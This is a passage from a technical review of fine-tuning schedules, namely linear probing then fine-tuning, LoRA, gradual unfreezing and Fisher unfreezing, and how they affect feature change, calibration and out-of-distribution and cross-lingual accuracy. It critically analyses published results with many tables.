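Suppose a head has one weight and reads a single feature, ignoring P, and the output has to rise by 0.6. With a head weight of 2, the feature must rise by 0.3. With a weight of 6, it need only rise by 0.1. At a learning rate where one gradient step moves the feature by the required 0.3 with the smaller head, the same step with the larger head moves it by 0.9 and raises the output by 5.4, well past the target. With a learning rate nine times lower, the larger head moves the feature by 0.1 and the output rises by exactly 0.6. A larger head therefore makes the features move faster at a given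 learning rate, but they don't need to move as far. To benefit from this, the second stage needs a small enough learning rate, and researchers who tune LP-FT usually end up with a lower one.

### Why probing enlarges the head

The head's weights grow because of cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Suppose a two-class head scores the correct class 2 points above the other. The correct class then gets a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. Doubling every weight in the head doubles the gap to 4 points, which raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02 without changing any decision. As long as the head classifies most examples correctly, training can lower the loss by scaling up its weights.

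Full fine-tuning relies less on enlarging the head, because it can also separate the classes by changing the features. Tomihari and Sato add that the head keeps growing because a probe rarely classifies its training data perfectly. This is doubtful, because when the classes overlap, a larger head also increases the loss on misclassified examples, so growth stops at a finite size. The head grows without limit only if a linear head can separate the classes and there is no penalty on large weights.

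Squared error doesn't produce the same pressure, since overshooting the label raises the loss. Theories that treat probing as linear regression, such as Kumar and colleagues', therefore leave the effect out. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026), which analyses a pretrained backbone with a new head of random Gaussian weights, also reduces probing to a standard linear regression.

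### Feature change in text classifiers

Tomihari and Sato tested their analysis on RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer Transformer similar to BERT. They used 13 text datasets, including RTE and CB (whether one text supports another), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), WSC (what a pronoun refers to) and Amazon product reviews. They fitted the probe by logistic regression with an L2 penalty, then fine-tuned with Adam. The table gives the size of the head's weight matrix and the average distance that fine-tuning moved the features.

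| Dataset | Head size after FT | Head size after probing | Feature change, FT | Feature change, LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.81 | 28.6 | 21.2 | 3.3 |
| BoolQ | 0.80 | 12.7 | 22.3 | 2.3 |
| CB | 0.95 | 33.5 | 21.1 | 11.5 |
| Amazon | 0.95 | 121 | 19.8 | 2.2 |
| WSC | 0.69 | 0.0002 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

During full fine-tuning, the head stayed about as small as it began. Probing enlarged it by a factor of 16 to more than 100, except on WSC, and the fine-tuning stage that followed hardly changed it. On RTE and BoolQ, the features moved 6 and 10 times less under LP-FT than under full fine-tuning, even though both methods used a learning rate of 0.00001. So a lower learning rate cannot fully explain why LP-FT preserves features.

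WSC is an exception. The probe learned nothing there, its head shrank almost to zero, and the features then moved nearly as far as under full fine-tuning. LP-FT also used a learning rate 100 times higher on WSC than on RTE, so the head is not the only possible cause. Every method scored 63.46% on WSC.

To vary size directly, Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head just before fine-tuning, over a range from 0.1 to 100. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, whether the heads were probed or random. Among large heads, probed ones generally changed the features less than random ones did, except on CB, which has only 225 training examples. Random heads are the better test of size, because enlarging one makes its predictions, including the wrong ones, more confident but no more accurate, so the average error at the start is at least as large as before. Head size therefore seems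 to matter independently of the quality of the probe.

Smaller feature changes did not improve accuracy much. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the models trained on Amazon reviews and judged sentiment in three other collections. Scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Method | Amazon (ID) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| FT | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
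| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| LP, then LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 |

LP-FT moved the features of the three OOD collections 8 to 11 times less than full fine-tuning, and its accuracy on them was 0.7 points higher on average, which is within the variation between runs. The uneven change central to the distortion theory is also hard to see here, since full fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar reviews by 18.3 to 20.3 and those of Amazon reviews by 19.8.

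On the in-distribution (ID) benchmarks, LP-FT beat full fine-tuning on five of eight datasets, tied on WSC and lost on two. The largest gain was 3.2 points, on CB, whose test set has 57 examples.

### Probing before LoRA

LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains a low-rank addition to it, W₀ + BA, in which B starts at zero and A at random. For a linear backbone, Tomihari and Sato prove that F, the part of the kernel that comes from updating the features, is close to σ²r times the F of full fine-tuning, where r is the rank of the addition and σ² is the variance of A's starting weights. The approximation is more reliable at higher ranks. LoRA thus resembles full fine-tuning with much smaller updates to the features.

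Measurements on CB fit this. F supplied about 20% of the initial change in output under full fine-tuning, 0.04% under LoRA and practically all of it under LP-FT. Once probing has fitted the head, nearly all the change in output during the second stage has to come through the backbone.

Probing before LoRA also reduced feature change, from 15.1 to 3.9 on RTE. LoRA alone scored 50.9% on the two-class sentiment dataset SST-2 and 68.4% on the paraphrase dataset MRPC, with no variation between seeds, which suggests that it always predicted the same class. Probing first raised these scores to 94.2% and 87.8%. But in the sentiment test above, it lowered LoRA's accuracy on all three OOD collections, by 0.6 to 6.5 points, while raising it by 2.1 points on Amazon. LoRA alone had the best OOD average of the five methods, although it moved the features several times further than LP-FT.

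### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A larger head pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, which can make the classifier overconfident. Tomihari and Sato grouped predictions into 15 bins by confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, and maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin.

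The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's scores by a number T chosen on validation data. This has the same effect as shrinking the head after training. With T = 2, the 4-point gap in the earlier example returns to 2 points and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

| Dataset and method | ECE before | ECE after | MCE before | MCE after |
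|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, FT | 21.2 | 5.1 | 53.1 | 25.9 |
| RTE, LP-FT | 21.7 | 5.5 | 64.0 | 13.9 |
| BoolQ, FT | 13.6 | 1.8 | 23.3 | 5.8 |
| BoolQ, LP-FT | 18.9 | 2.4 | 40.8 | 5.2 |
| CoLA, FT | 15.1 | 4.5 | 47.2 | 24.4 |
| CoLA, LP-FT | 15.7 | 9.5 | 54.6 | 20.3 |

Before temperature scaling, LP-FT had the higher ECE on six of the eight benchmark datasets, but on four of those the difference was about a point or less. Full fine-tuning was also badly overconfident, even though its head was 35 times smaller on RTE. So the head's size can explain only LP-FT's extra error, which is clearest in the worst bins. Temperature scaling removed most of the error for both methods on RTE and BoolQ, but it worked less well on CoLA and made calibration slightly worse on WSC.

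### How much error the probe leaves

Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) had earlier studied the other quantity in the formula, the errors δᵢ, in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*. They call the average length of δᵢ at the start of the second stage the "energy". With two classes, the energy is 0.71 if the head gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, and 0.14 if it gives a probability of 0.9. They prove that the average distance the features move is at most a constant times this energy, assuming that the errors shrink steadily during fine-tuning and that the kernel hardly changes.

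If probing runs until the head fits the training data almost perfectly, little error remains and the features barely change during fine-tuning. This is ideal only if the pretrained features already suit the task. Otherwise the features need to adapt, and Ren and colleagues argue for stopping the probe before it converges.

They also worked out what intermediate amounts of error do, in the same two-layer linear network that Kumar and colleagues used. With one training example, the overlap between the original backbone and the fine-tuned one is a constant plus

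C q₀ (y − q₀),

where q₀ is the prediction after probing, y the target and C a positive number. The overlap is greatest at q₀ = y/2, when the probe has got halfway. At that point fine-tuning mostly stretches the features along their original directions, which can pull overlapping classes apart without rearranging them. With a converged probe the features barely change, and with a random head their directions can change in unpredictable ways.

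Ren and colleagues treat C as fixed, but it depends on the size of the head, which Tomihari and Sato later found to vary greatly. The constant in Ren and colleagues' upper bound on feature movement also depends on the head's size.

A swapping experiment supports their account of the features. Ren and colleagues pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and adapted it to rotated and enlarged digits after seven different lengths of probing. They then combined every fine-tuned backbone with every head, without further training. Backbones fine-tuned from a random or barely trained head worked poorly with the other heads, while those fine-tuned after longer probing were largely interchangeable. This suggests that longer probing had kept the features in the same arrangement.

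### Stopping the probe early

Ren and colleagues then tried probing for between 0 and 200 epochs before fine-tuning and picked the number with the best validation accuracy. Most of the tasks were image classification, but Tox21 involved predicting whether molecules are toxic.

| Task | Pretraining | Probe's training accuracy | FT | 200 epochs of probing, then FT | Best number of epochs, then FT |
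|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ImageNet, no labels | 59.7 | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| Flowers | ImageNet labels | 85.8 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| Flowers | CIFAR-10 labels | 7.0 | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |
| STL | ImageNet, no labels | 91.9 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| STL | ImageNet labels | 96.3 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| STL | CIFAR-10 labels | 75.2 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, no labels | 56.4 | 80.4 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
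| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet labels | 62.7 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 labels | 11.7 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| Tox21 | Molecule labels | 79.1 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 83.3 |

Partial probing had the highest score in all ten rows, but it beat the better of no probing and long probing by more than one point in only three. Some lead was likely because the search included both 0 and 200 epochs. More strikingly, long probing did worse than no probing in six of the ten rows, including all three that used the CIFAR-10-pretrained backbone, which had the poorest features.

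The remaining error doesn't explain every result. On Flowers with CIFAR-10 pretraining, the probe classified only 7% of its training images correctly, leaving almost as much error as a random head would. That should have let the features adapt, yet the result was 17 points worse than without probing. The head may have grown so large over 200 epochs of training that it held back feature changes the task needed, but Ren and colleagues did not report head sizes for these runs.

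When the probe reaches high training accuracy too quickly to be stopped at the right moment, Ren and colleagues suggest label smoothing. The probe trains on softened labels, for example 90% the correct class and 10% spread evenly over all classes. Fine-tuning then uses the original labels, so some error always remains after probing. On STL this raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.3% with one ImageNet backbone and from 97.6% to 97.9% with another. Smoothing in both stages removed about 70% of the gain, broadly in line with the energy argument, which predicts that the gain should disappear. Smoothing only in the second stage lowered accuracy to 93.2% and 97.0%, because the features then had to adapt towards less confident predictions.

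The opposite problem arises when a linear head can't fit the data and leaves too much error. With a backbone pretrained without labels, replacing the linear head with a two-layer one raised the probe's training accuracy on DomainNet sketches from 78% to 95% and final accuracy from 61.5% to 63.8%. With a backbone pretrained on ImageNet labels, the same change lowered final accuracy from 72.5% to 69.7%.

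All of these scores are ID, so they don't show whether partial probing helps under distribution shift. In the linear theory, partial probing should hurt when the pretrained features are good. In the earlier two-axis example, stopping the probe at 0.5 instead of 0.75 gives 0.40 on the unseen axis, where the correct value is 0.45 and full fine-tuning from zero gives 0.36.

Some practitioners skip the probe but still avoid a randomly initialised head. *Meta-Learning Hyperparameters for Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets the head's weights for each class to the average of the frozen backbone's features over that class's training examples, to give training a robust starting point. The magnitude of these weights depends on the magnitude of the features, not on how long a probe has trained.

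### Probes that rely on the simplest feature

A head that is the right size and leaves the right amount of error can still rely on the wrong features. Trivedi and colleagues studied this with the paired photographs and digits described earlier, in which the photograph determines the label and the digit is an easy shortcut. The drop in accuracy from test sets with matching digits to ones with random digits shows how much a network relies on the digits. After training on data in which 99% of pairs matched, full fine-tuning scored 99.3% on STL photographs with matching digits, 63 points more than with random ones. The drop was 15 points for linear probing, 17 for LP-FT and 84 for a network trained from scratch.

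LP-FT can still inherit a shortcut from its probe. Features move in the directions V₀ᵀδᵢ, so they change only along directions that the head already reads. If the probe reaches a low loss from the digits alone, the gradients that reach the backbone carry little information about the photographs. Trivedi and colleagues therefore changed the probing stage, in three alternative ways:

- Virtual adversarial training (VAT), the variant mentioned in the previous section, keeps the head's answers stable when its input features change slightly.
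- Uncertainty-driven perturbation (UDP) alters the features in the direction that makes the head least certain, and trains the head on the altered features.
- A "soup" trains several sparse heads together and averages their weights, so that the result doesn't depend on one feature.

On the synthetic data, all three methods raised LP-FT's accuracy with random digits by at least 2 points. Using VAT or UDP only in the fine-tuning stage gave lower accuracy, by up to 4 points for UDP, as expected if the probe already relies on the shortcut.

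On real images, the effect depended on the dataset. In the table, "corrupted" is accuracy on ID test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur. Calibration error is the typical gap, in points, between confidence and accuracy on OOD images.

| Method | CIFAR-10: OOD | Corrupted | Calibration error | Living-17: OOD | Corrupted | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 81.9 | 69.1 | 13.0 | 81.2 | 70.1 | 8.8 |
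| FT | 87.5 | 74.3 | 7.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 7.1 |
| LP-FT | 86.8 | 69.2 | 11.4 | 82.6 | 74.3 | 12.6 |
| VAT probe, then FT | 89.0 | 74.4 | 8.2 | 82.5 | 74.3 | 12.3 |
| UDP probe, then FT | 88.5 | 70.3 | 7.6 | 82.7 | 74.5 | 12.4 |
| Soup probe, then FT | 88.9 | 70.3 | 7.8 | 81.6 | 74.6 | 13.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the modified probes gained about 2 points of OOD accuracy over ordinary LP-FT and cut its OOD calibration error by about a third. VAT also closed LP-FT's 5-point gap to full fine-tuning on corrupted images. On Living-17, the modified probes made almost no difference. On DomainNet, OOD accuracy stayed within about 0.3 points of ordinary LP-FT, and accuracy on corrupted sketches rose by at most 1.2 points. The paper gives conflicting calibration figures for DomainNet. Shortcuts in the probe seem to be a minor problem on Living-17 and DomainNet, where LP-FT already works well.

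Trivedi and colleagues also ranked the three basic methods on each measure and averaged the ranks over the three datasets, with 1 the best. LP-FT averaged 1.33 for OOD accuracy but 2.33 for OOD calibration, the worst of the three, compared with 1.67 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also ranked best against adversarial attacks, which alter pixels slightly to fool the network. On DomainNet it kept 41.6% accuracy under attack, and LP-FT kept 19.3%.

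Tomihari and Sato's remedy for overconfidence, temperature scaling, may not carry over to shifted data. On Living-17, LP-FT had a calibration error of 2.2 points on ID images and 12.6 on OOD images. A temperature chosen on ID validation data would barely change the model's confidence, so it would leave most of the OOD error in place.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

The three analyses are mathematically compatible, because the size of V₀, the size of the errors δᵢ and the directions that V₀ uses all appear in the same expression for feature change. In all three, a probed head usually reduces this change.

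The studies give different advice on how long to probe. Tomihari and Sato see the larger head that comes with longer probing as mostly an advantage, although it worsens calibration, which can be repaired. Ren and colleagues expect long probing to do harm whenever the features need to adapt, and their results with CIFAR-10 backbones support this. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the length of probing matters less than what the probe learns, since a probe that has learned a shortcut will pass it on no matter when probing stops.

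Most of the experiments don't separate the effect of the head's error from that of its size. Label smoothing leaves more error, as Ren and colleagues intended, but it also removes the incentive to keep enlarging the head, and either effect would make the features move further. Enlarging a probed head also changes its errors. Rescaling a random head comes closest to isolating size, and the results support an independent role for it, but Tomihari and Sato measured feature change in that experiment, not OOD accuracy. Feature change is often a poor guide to OOD accuracy. On text, probing before LoRA reduced both, while on CIFAR-10 a VAT probe raised OOD accuracy with almost no effect on feature change.

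## Both schedules on language models

Most of the evidence that linear probing then fine-tuning helps on unfamiliar data comes from images. On unfamiliar text, Tomihari and Sato found no clear advantage over full fine-tuning, and the gain was small on a larger English benchmark. Gradual unfreezing has done better on text, mainly in experiments where the pretrained weights never change.

### LP-FT on English text

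GLUE is a standard collection of English language-understanding tasks. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned it into a test of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. They kept the original training data for eight GLUE tasks and added 13 test sets from other sources with the same labels. For example, a model trained to judge film reviews from one collection is tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. They tuned 18 pretrained models on in-distribution (ID) data and tested them on the new sources without further training.

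The size of the drop depends heavily on the task. RoBERTa-base, the model in Tomihari and Sato's experiments, averaged 84.1 on ID data and 62.1 on OOD data. Its sentiment accuracy barely fell (94.3% to 92.9%), but its score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 63.3 to 15.5 on sentences from school English exams. Some of these tests change the task as well as the inputs. For example, one model is trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested on whether two sentences mean the same. "A man is walking" follows from "a man is walking his dog", but they are not paraphrases, so the correct label for the same pair can differ.

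Yang and colleagues compared LP-FT with full fine-tuning and linear probing on only one task, MNLI, in which the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The OOD examples come from three other datasets, on which ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base scored about 11 points lower than on ID examples. Linear probing did badly on both ID and OOD data. LP-FT did slightly better than full fine-tuning on OOD data, but the paper shows these scores only in a bar chart, without exact values or spreads.

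The poor result for linear probing may explain why LP-FT improved results only slightly. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, freezing the backbone helps only when its features already suit the task. RoBERTa learned its features by filling in missing words, and a linear head can't easily use them to detect whether one sentence contradicts another. The features therefore have to change a lot in the second stage, and the head from the first stage does little to protect them.

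### Larger language models

RoBERTa-base has 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Tests of either schedule under distribution shift on much larger language models seem to be rare, even in 2025 and 2026. Some developers use gradual unfreezing on larger models. *MOSS-Speech* (2025), a model that answers speech with speech, starts from a text backbone and unfreezes 32 of its layers from the top down. Each layer starts 5,000 steps after the one above it, so the lowest starts at step 155,000. A layer's learning rate is zero until its turn, rises for 2,000 steps and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. All the layers reach that minimum at the same step, so lower layers train for less time. The stated purpose is to adapt the text backbone in a controlled and stable way, which is close to the original motive for gradual unfreezing. This use of the schedule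 does not test its effect on OOD accuracy.

Large models can also be used without fine-tuning, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Yuan et al. (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP*, compared five large language models with smaller fine-tuned ones. With enough ID training data, the fine-tuned models did much better on ID examples, while large models with examples in the prompt did better on OOD examples. In contrast, Yang and colleagues found that ELECTRA-large, a fine-tuned model with 334 million parameters, beat GPT-3.5 on seven of the eight OOD tasks when GPT-3.5 saw one example per label. The choice of test data may explain some of the disagreement, since Yuan et al. also argue that the shifts in earlier text studies were not challenging enough.

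### Training on English and testing on other languages

Liu and colleagues studied a harder shift, in which a model trains on a task in English and then performs it in languages for which it has seen no labelled examples. They used two multilingual Transformers, mBERT and XLM-R, each with 12 layers and pretrained on about 100 languages. Instead of updating these backbones, they trained adapters, following a method called MAD-X:

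1. Train a language adapter for each language, by filling in missing words in text from that language.
2. Insert the English language adapter and a new, randomly initialised task adapter into every layer. Train only the task adapters and the head, on English examples of the task.
3. To test in another language, replace the English language adapter with that language's adapter and keep the task adapters and the head.

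A task adapter compresses the features at one layer to a sixteenth of their size, applies a nonlinearity and expands them again. The schedules unfreeze these adapters, not the backbone layers.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the backbone and language adapters stay frozen and the task adapters start from random values, so training cannot overwrite pretrained weights. Any gain from gradual unfreezing must therefore come from something other than reduced forgetting. In the T5 experiments, by contrast, the backbone itself was gradually unfrozen, which slightly lowered accuracy on ID data.

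Feature distortion can still occur, because this setup has both conditions that Kumar and colleagues' explanation requires, a randomly initialised head and trainable features. The task adapters change the features that reach the head, just as updates to the backbone would. They train only on English, so they change the features of English sentences to suit the head. The features of Thai sentences change in the same way only to the extent that the backbone represents the two languages alike, so a head that fits the changed English features may fit the Thai ones badly.

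Swapping the language adapters may add its own mismatch, because the task adapters and the head were never trained on the output of the Thai language adapter. Kunz and Holmström (2024), in *The Impact of Language Adapters in Cross-Lingual Transfer for NLU*, tested the effect of including the target-language adapter, using two multilingual models and three datasets, and found that the effect was highly inconsistent. Some of the variation between languages in the results below may therefore come from the swap rather than the training schedule.

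### Standard training, random order and gradual unfreezing

Liu and colleagues tested on four datasets and chose all settings using English data. XQuAD and MLQA contain questions about passages, and both use the English training data described earlier. XNLI is a multilingual version of MNLI, with 392,700 English training examples. In XCOPA, which has 400, the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event.

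They compared gradual unfreezing with standard training, in which all the adapters train from the start, and with a schedule that unfreezes a randomly chosen layer every k steps. The random schedule shows how much of the benefit comes from delaying some of the adapters, regardless of which ones. Scores are F1 for question answering and accuracy for the other tasks, averaged over all languages except English and reported with the spread over four runs.

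| Test set | Model | Standard | Random order | GU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | mBERT | 60.63 ± 1.04 | 61.68 ± 0.33 | 63.48 ± 0.22 |
| XQuAD | XLM-R | 70.09 ± 0.60 | 69.99 ± 1.47 | 73.04 ± 0.22 |
| MLQA | mBERT | 55.40 ± 0.94 | 55.93 ± 0.21 | 57.37 ± 0.32 |
| MLQA | XLM-R | 61.31 ± 0.46 | 61.36 ± 1.69 | 63.47 ± 0.12 |
| XNLI | mBERT | 57.78 ± 1.68 | 59.87 ± 0.96 | 61.67 ± 1.04 |
| XNLI | XLM-R | 73.31 ± 0.44 | 72.68 ± 0.56 | 73.44 ± 0.24 |
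| XCOPA | mBERT | 53.99 ± 0.49 | 53.84 ± 0.71 | 54.29 ± 0.60 |
| XCOPA | XLM-R | 55.93 ± 1.58 | 57.05 ± 0.42 | 58.24 ± 1.11 |

Gradual unfreezing had the highest average in all eight rows. It beat standard training by about 2 points on average, while random order beat it by only about half a point. On question answering, the gains from gradual unfreezing were several times the spread between its runs, and random order with XLM-R did no better than standard training. So delaying some adapters is not enough, and the order matters. Two further runs that unfroze from the bottom layer upwards did worse than standard training on all six combinations tested, although their English scores stayed within about a point of gradual unfreezing's. XLM-R scored 65.44 on XQuAD with this bottom-up order.

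The clearest exception is XLM-R on XNLI, where gradual unfreezing gained 0.13 points. Full fine-tuning of the backbone scored 73.43 there, almost the same as standard adapter training, so there was no shortfall for gradual unfreezing to make up. Standard adapter training did fall short in the other cases with published figures. For mBERT, full fine-tuning scored well above it on both XNLI (63.60) and XQuAD (63.33), and gradual unfreezing closed about two-thirds of the gap on XNLI and all of it on XQuAD. For XLM-R on XQuAD, gradual unfreezing scored a point higher than full fine-tuning, which scored 71.98.

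An average over languages can also conceal where the gain occurs. For mBERT on XNLI, nearly all of it comes from two languages:

| Language | Standard | Random order | GU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 42.1 | 54.0 | 62.8 |
| Swahili | 37.5 | 46.0 | 54.1 |
| Thai | 40.9 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Mean of the other eight | 64.4 | 64.6 | 65.3 |

Guessing among three answers gives about 33% accuracy, so standard training did little better than chance in Arabic, Swahili and Thai. Gradual unfreezing greatly improved accuracy in Arabic and Swahili but not in Thai, and gained about a point on the other eight languages. With XLM-R on XQuAD, it improved all ten languages, by between 1.9 and 6.0 points. This is better evidence of a general effect than mBERT's larger average gain on XNLI.

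Differences in training settings complicate some rows. On question answering, standard training of XLM-R used a learning rate of 0.0002 and the unfreezing schedules used 0.0005. Each was the best value found for its method on English data, but some of the gain may come from the higher rate. This is less likely because random-order unfreezing also used the higher rate and gained nothing. XCOPA is harder to interpret because standard training ran for 500 epochs, while the unfreezing schedules ran for 5,000 epochs with a learning rate ten times lower. Liu and colleagues report that standard training did not benefit from the longer, slower run, but GU's lead over random order on XCOPA is within the spread for both models.

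English scores alone would not have been enough to identify the best schedule. With XLM-R on XQuAD, random order scored 84.76 in English and gradual unfreezing 84.49, but gradual unfreezing was 3 points better in the other languages. With mBERT on XNLI, gradual unfreezing scored 81.79 in English against 82.05 for standard training, but was 3.9 points better in the other languages. In these cases gradual unfreezing raised OOD accuracy without a matching rise in ID accuracy, as expected from a gain in robustness.

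Liu and colleagues also cut the English training data to 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, and the differences between models persisted. XLM-R gained 4.3, 2.7 and 3.5 points on XQuAD at the three sizes but at most 0.1 on XNLI. mBERT gained between 0.5 and 0.7 points on XQuAD, which is within the spread, and between 0.8 and 2.0 on XNLI. Scarce data alone therefore doesn't make gradual unfreezing useful.

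The random-order results are also relevant to feature distortion. If the schedule helped only by giving the head time to align before most of the features could change, a random order should provide much of the benefit, because it also keeps most adapters frozen early on. It provided about half the benefit for mBERT on XNLI and none for XLM-R on question answering. But a random order can unfreeze a low layer early, and a change there affects every layer above it, which could distort the features more than a change near the top. Liu and colleagues did not measure how far the features moved in English or in other languages, so distortion remains a possible explanation that nobody has tested in this setting.

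### LoRA and other models

Liu and colleagues replaced the task adapters with LoRA to check whether the effect depends on one kind of adapter. They applied rank-8 LoRA to two of the attention matrices in each layer.

| Test set | Model | LoRA | LoRA + GU |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | mBERT | 61.53 ± 0.37 | 63.12 ± 0.20 |
| XQuAD | XLM-R | 68.92 ± 1.16 | 72.27 ± 0.12 |
| MLQA | mBERT | 55.55 ± 0.60 | 56.52 ± 0.78 |
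| MLQA | XLM-R | 59.40 ± 0.61 | 63.11 ± 0.35 |
| XNLI | mBERT | 65.27 ± 0.02 | 65.33 ± 0.15 |
| XNLI | XLM-R | 72.98 ± 0.33 | 73.43 ± 0.20 |
| XCOPA | mBERT | 53.43 ± 1.05 | 54.67 ± 0.45 |
| XCOPA | XLM-R | 55.46 ± 0.88 | 55.07 ± 1.37 |

For XLM-R on question answering, the gains were as large as before or larger (3.4 and 3.7 points), and both methods used the same learning rate this time. This is the study's strongest support for the schedule. But the gain disappeared for mBERT on XNLI, where LoRA without a schedule reached 65.27, which is 7.5 points above standard training with the other adapters and 1.7 above full fine-tuning. The earlier 3.9-point gain there seems to have come from repairing a weakness of one kind of adapter in a few languages, which LoRA mostly avoided.

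Results on a third backbone, mDeBERTa, were mixed. Gradual unfreezing raised its MLQA score from 65.59 to 67.08 but lowered its XNLI score from 74.09 to 73.54, a drop within the spread. Liu and colleagues treat these runs as preliminary because even standard adapters trailed full fine-tuning by a wide margin on XNLI and XCOPA with this model.

A separate group found the same benefit in models that process images and text together. Reinhardt, Geigle and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Vision-Language Cross-Lingual Transfer with Scheduled Unfreezing*, tested two such models on three tasks in languages without labelled training data. Unfreezing in stages consistently improved scores, by up to 10 points for answering questions about pictures.

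### LP-FT against gradual unfreezing

Liu and colleagues also ran LP-FT with the task adapters. Both schedules narrowed the gap to full fine-tuning, and gradual unfreezing did better than LP-FT. The LP-FT scores appear only in a chart, so the size of the difference is unclear.

The short probing stage may have put LP-FT at a disadvantage in this comparison. On question answering it lasted 800 steps, less than a third of one pass through the training data. For mBERT on XNLI the chosen k was 25, so the head trained on only 3,200 of the 392,700 examples before the rest of the model started training, which is hardly different from standard training. The search covered values of k up to 1,000 and selected among them on English data, so a longer probe might have done better. However, the MNLI results in GLUE-X suggest that a linear head on frozen features performs poorly on this kind of task, so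 even a converged probe may not have helped much.

### The Fisher trace

To find out why gradual unfreezing helps when nothing can be forgotten, Liu and colleagues tracked how sensitive the model's predictions were to its trainable weights. Their measure is the trace of the Fisher information matrix F:

tr(F) = E_x E_(y∼p_w(y|x)) ‖∇_w log p_w(y | x)‖².

Here w denotes the trainable weights, and p_w(y | x) is the probability the model gives to label y for input x. To compute the trace of the Fisher information matrix F, one runs a batch through the model, draws a label for each input at random from the model's predicted probabilities, and averages the squared length of the gradient of that label's log-probability. A small change δ in the weights changes the predicted probabilities by about ½ δᵀFδ, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If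 the trace is close to zero, small changes to the weights hardly affect the predictions.

The labels must be drawn from the model, not taken from the dataset, and the difference matters once the model is confident. Take a two-class classifier with one weight and an input of 1, and let p be the probability it gives to the first class. The gradient is 1 − p if the first class is drawn and −p if the second is, so the average squared gradient is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an undecided model and 0.0475 for one with p = 0.95.

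If the weight belongs to an adapter below the head, the head's weight v multiplies the gradient and the trace becomes v²p(1 − p). Suppose v starts at 0.1 with p = 0.5, grows to 1 with p = 0.7, and ends at 1.5 with p = 0.97 (invented figures). The trace goes from 0.0025 to 0.21 and back down to 0.07. The trace should therefore rise and fall somewhat in any run that starts from a small head and ends with confident predictions.

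Liu and colleagues computed the trace every 100 steps and divided it by the number of adapters training at that step. This normalised trace rose much higher under gradual unfreezing than under standard training and formed a distinct hill, which they call a learning period. They attribute the height to the model having fewer weights at the start to encode the same data. The English validation score rose quickly as the trace fell from its peak.

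### Ten schedules and their trace curves

To see whether the shape of the hill is related to accuracy in other languages, they compared ten unfreezing orders, all starting with the top layer, layer 11. One was the usual top-down order. The other nine were random orders in which layer 10 or layer 9 came second, such as 11, 10, 1, 0, 3, 9, 6, 8, 2, 5, 7, 4. They ran the comparison on the two settings where the order had the most effect, XLM-R on question answering and mBERT on XNLI. They then grouped the runs whose cross-lingual scores were within a point of each other and averaged the trace curves in each group.

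The groups with better cross-lingual scores tended to have a wider hill, often with a higher peak early in training. Liu and colleagues concluded that inducing a large trace and a long learning period should help generalisation when there is nothing to forget. Earlier, Jastrzebski and colleagues (2021) had instead found that a learning rate that is too small produces a high early peak and worse accuracy, and that penalising the trace improves accuracy. They tested on ID data and trained with a different optimiser, so both findings may be right, but a high trace does not help in every setting.

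### Fisher unfreezing

Liu and colleagues next used the trace to choose the order. Their method, Fisher unfreezing (FUN), works like gradual unfreezing except for the selection rule:

1. Start with the head and the top task adapter trainable.
2. Every k steps, copy the model and use 40 batches of training data to estimate the trace for each adapter that is still frozen.
3. Unfreeze the adapter with the largest trace, and continue until all are training.

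The extra computation is small because it happens only once per layer. The rule does not use a layer's position, but it mostly produced the top-down order. The match was nearly perfect with mBERT, while the order varied more with XLM-R, which Liu and colleagues attributed to noise in the estimates. One order it produced was 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 1, 5, 4, 2, 0, 3.

FUN was also about as accurate as gradual unfreezing, scoring 72.34 against 73.04 with XLM-R on XQuAD and 61.36 against 61.67 with mBERT on XNLI. Liu and colleagues infer that gradual unfreezing implicitly maximises the trace at every unfreezing step. This would give a theoretical reason for the schedule, which Howard and Ruder had justified on the grounds that lower layers are more general.

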